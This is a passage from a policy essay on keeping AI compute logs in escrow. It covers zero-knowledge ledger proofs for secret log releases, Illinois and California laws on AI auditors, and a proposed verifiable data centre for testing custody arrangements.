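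Even when requests for logs are secret, the public may still need to know whether releases follow the rules. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues addressed this problem for American surveillance orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). Judges often seal these orders, many of them indefinitely, so outsiders can't check how investigators used them. In the paper's design, judges, investigators and companies post cryptographic fingerprints of their secret documents to a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with zero-knowledge proofs that the documents are consistent with each other. The judges can also compute national totals together without revealing their individual figures.

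For compute logs, the same method might work like this:

1. The verifier posts a fingerprint of its request.
2. The arbitrator posts a fingerprint of the decision, which states the maximum number of rows and the date by which the operator must learn of the release.
3. The custodian posts a fingerprint of the rows it released, with a proof that they were within the arbitrator's limits.
4. On the agreed date, the operator receives the documents and checks them against the fingerprints.

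Anyone reading the ledger could spot a release without a matching decision, or an overdue notice, without learning whom the case concerned. But a proof can only test the rule written into it. Even a valid proof that every ICE request had passed the IRS's lax address check would not have helped the people whose addresses ICE received. People therefore still have to read a sample of the approvals. The ledger also can't reveal a disclosure that nobody posted to it, such as a file that an employee carried out of the building.

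### Auditors under the California and Illinois laws

No American law yet provides for a custodian of compute logs, but two states have begun to regulate AI auditors. Illinois requires audits, and California regulates the auditors.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later. Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks.

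The auditor may see all the materials it needs, which could sometimes include compute logs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, required the framework to describe how the developer reviews its safety measures before using a new model extensively inside the company. The simplest way to check when the developer first used the model would be to look for it in the job entries.

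But the auditor probably could not keep those entries. The May version let the developer make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, and forbid the auditor to copy them, remove them or take notes. According to DLA Piper, auditors under the signed law must also follow the developer's security protocols. The developer can redact the audit report before sending it to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The full evidence therefore stays with the company under audit, which must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

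StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

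Under SB 813, the audited company may pay the organization at market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. Each organization must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. It may redact this report, but must keep the redacted information for five years. SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

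An earlier version of the bill included a state commission on AI safety and the task of developing minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the amendments of 24 August that removed these provisions, but still considered the bill premature. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), BSA opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them.

The second law is stronger. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before they can audit compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct there, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and they may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred such jobs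 for 12 months after the audit, which is closer to the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want.

Neither California law covers the custody of compute logs. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts audits, so a firm that only stored encrypted records would not qualify. A custodian that also tested deposits might count as an auditor if a state law required those deposits, but none does. The grounds for suspension, especially those on documentation and cybersecurity, would still be a useful start for a law on custodians. Such a law would also need rules on access records, deletion and who takes over the archive if the custodian closes.

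The six companies in the September accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before the registry has to open. Illinois audits will start in between. Contracts signed during this gap may establish practices that regulators later find hard to change, including who keeps the evidence.

Other governments are still deciding how to supervise auditors. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill that would have the federal government license and oversee verification organizations, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. The EU chose its own experts instead of licensing firms that companies hire, and appointed 60 in June 2026, according to Stan.

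The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published two months after Newsom signed the two laws, concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. It also recommends that the government get enough information about serious incidents and that it prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Compute logs could help with both, since they would show which jobs were running during an incident and how much research the company's own models had started.

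IFP's proposed consortium could test how to hold such logs before any law requires escrow. It would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could run a whole escrow using invented jobs like mchen's and no real secrets. They could then invite hackers to try to steal the logs and check whether the custodian notices.
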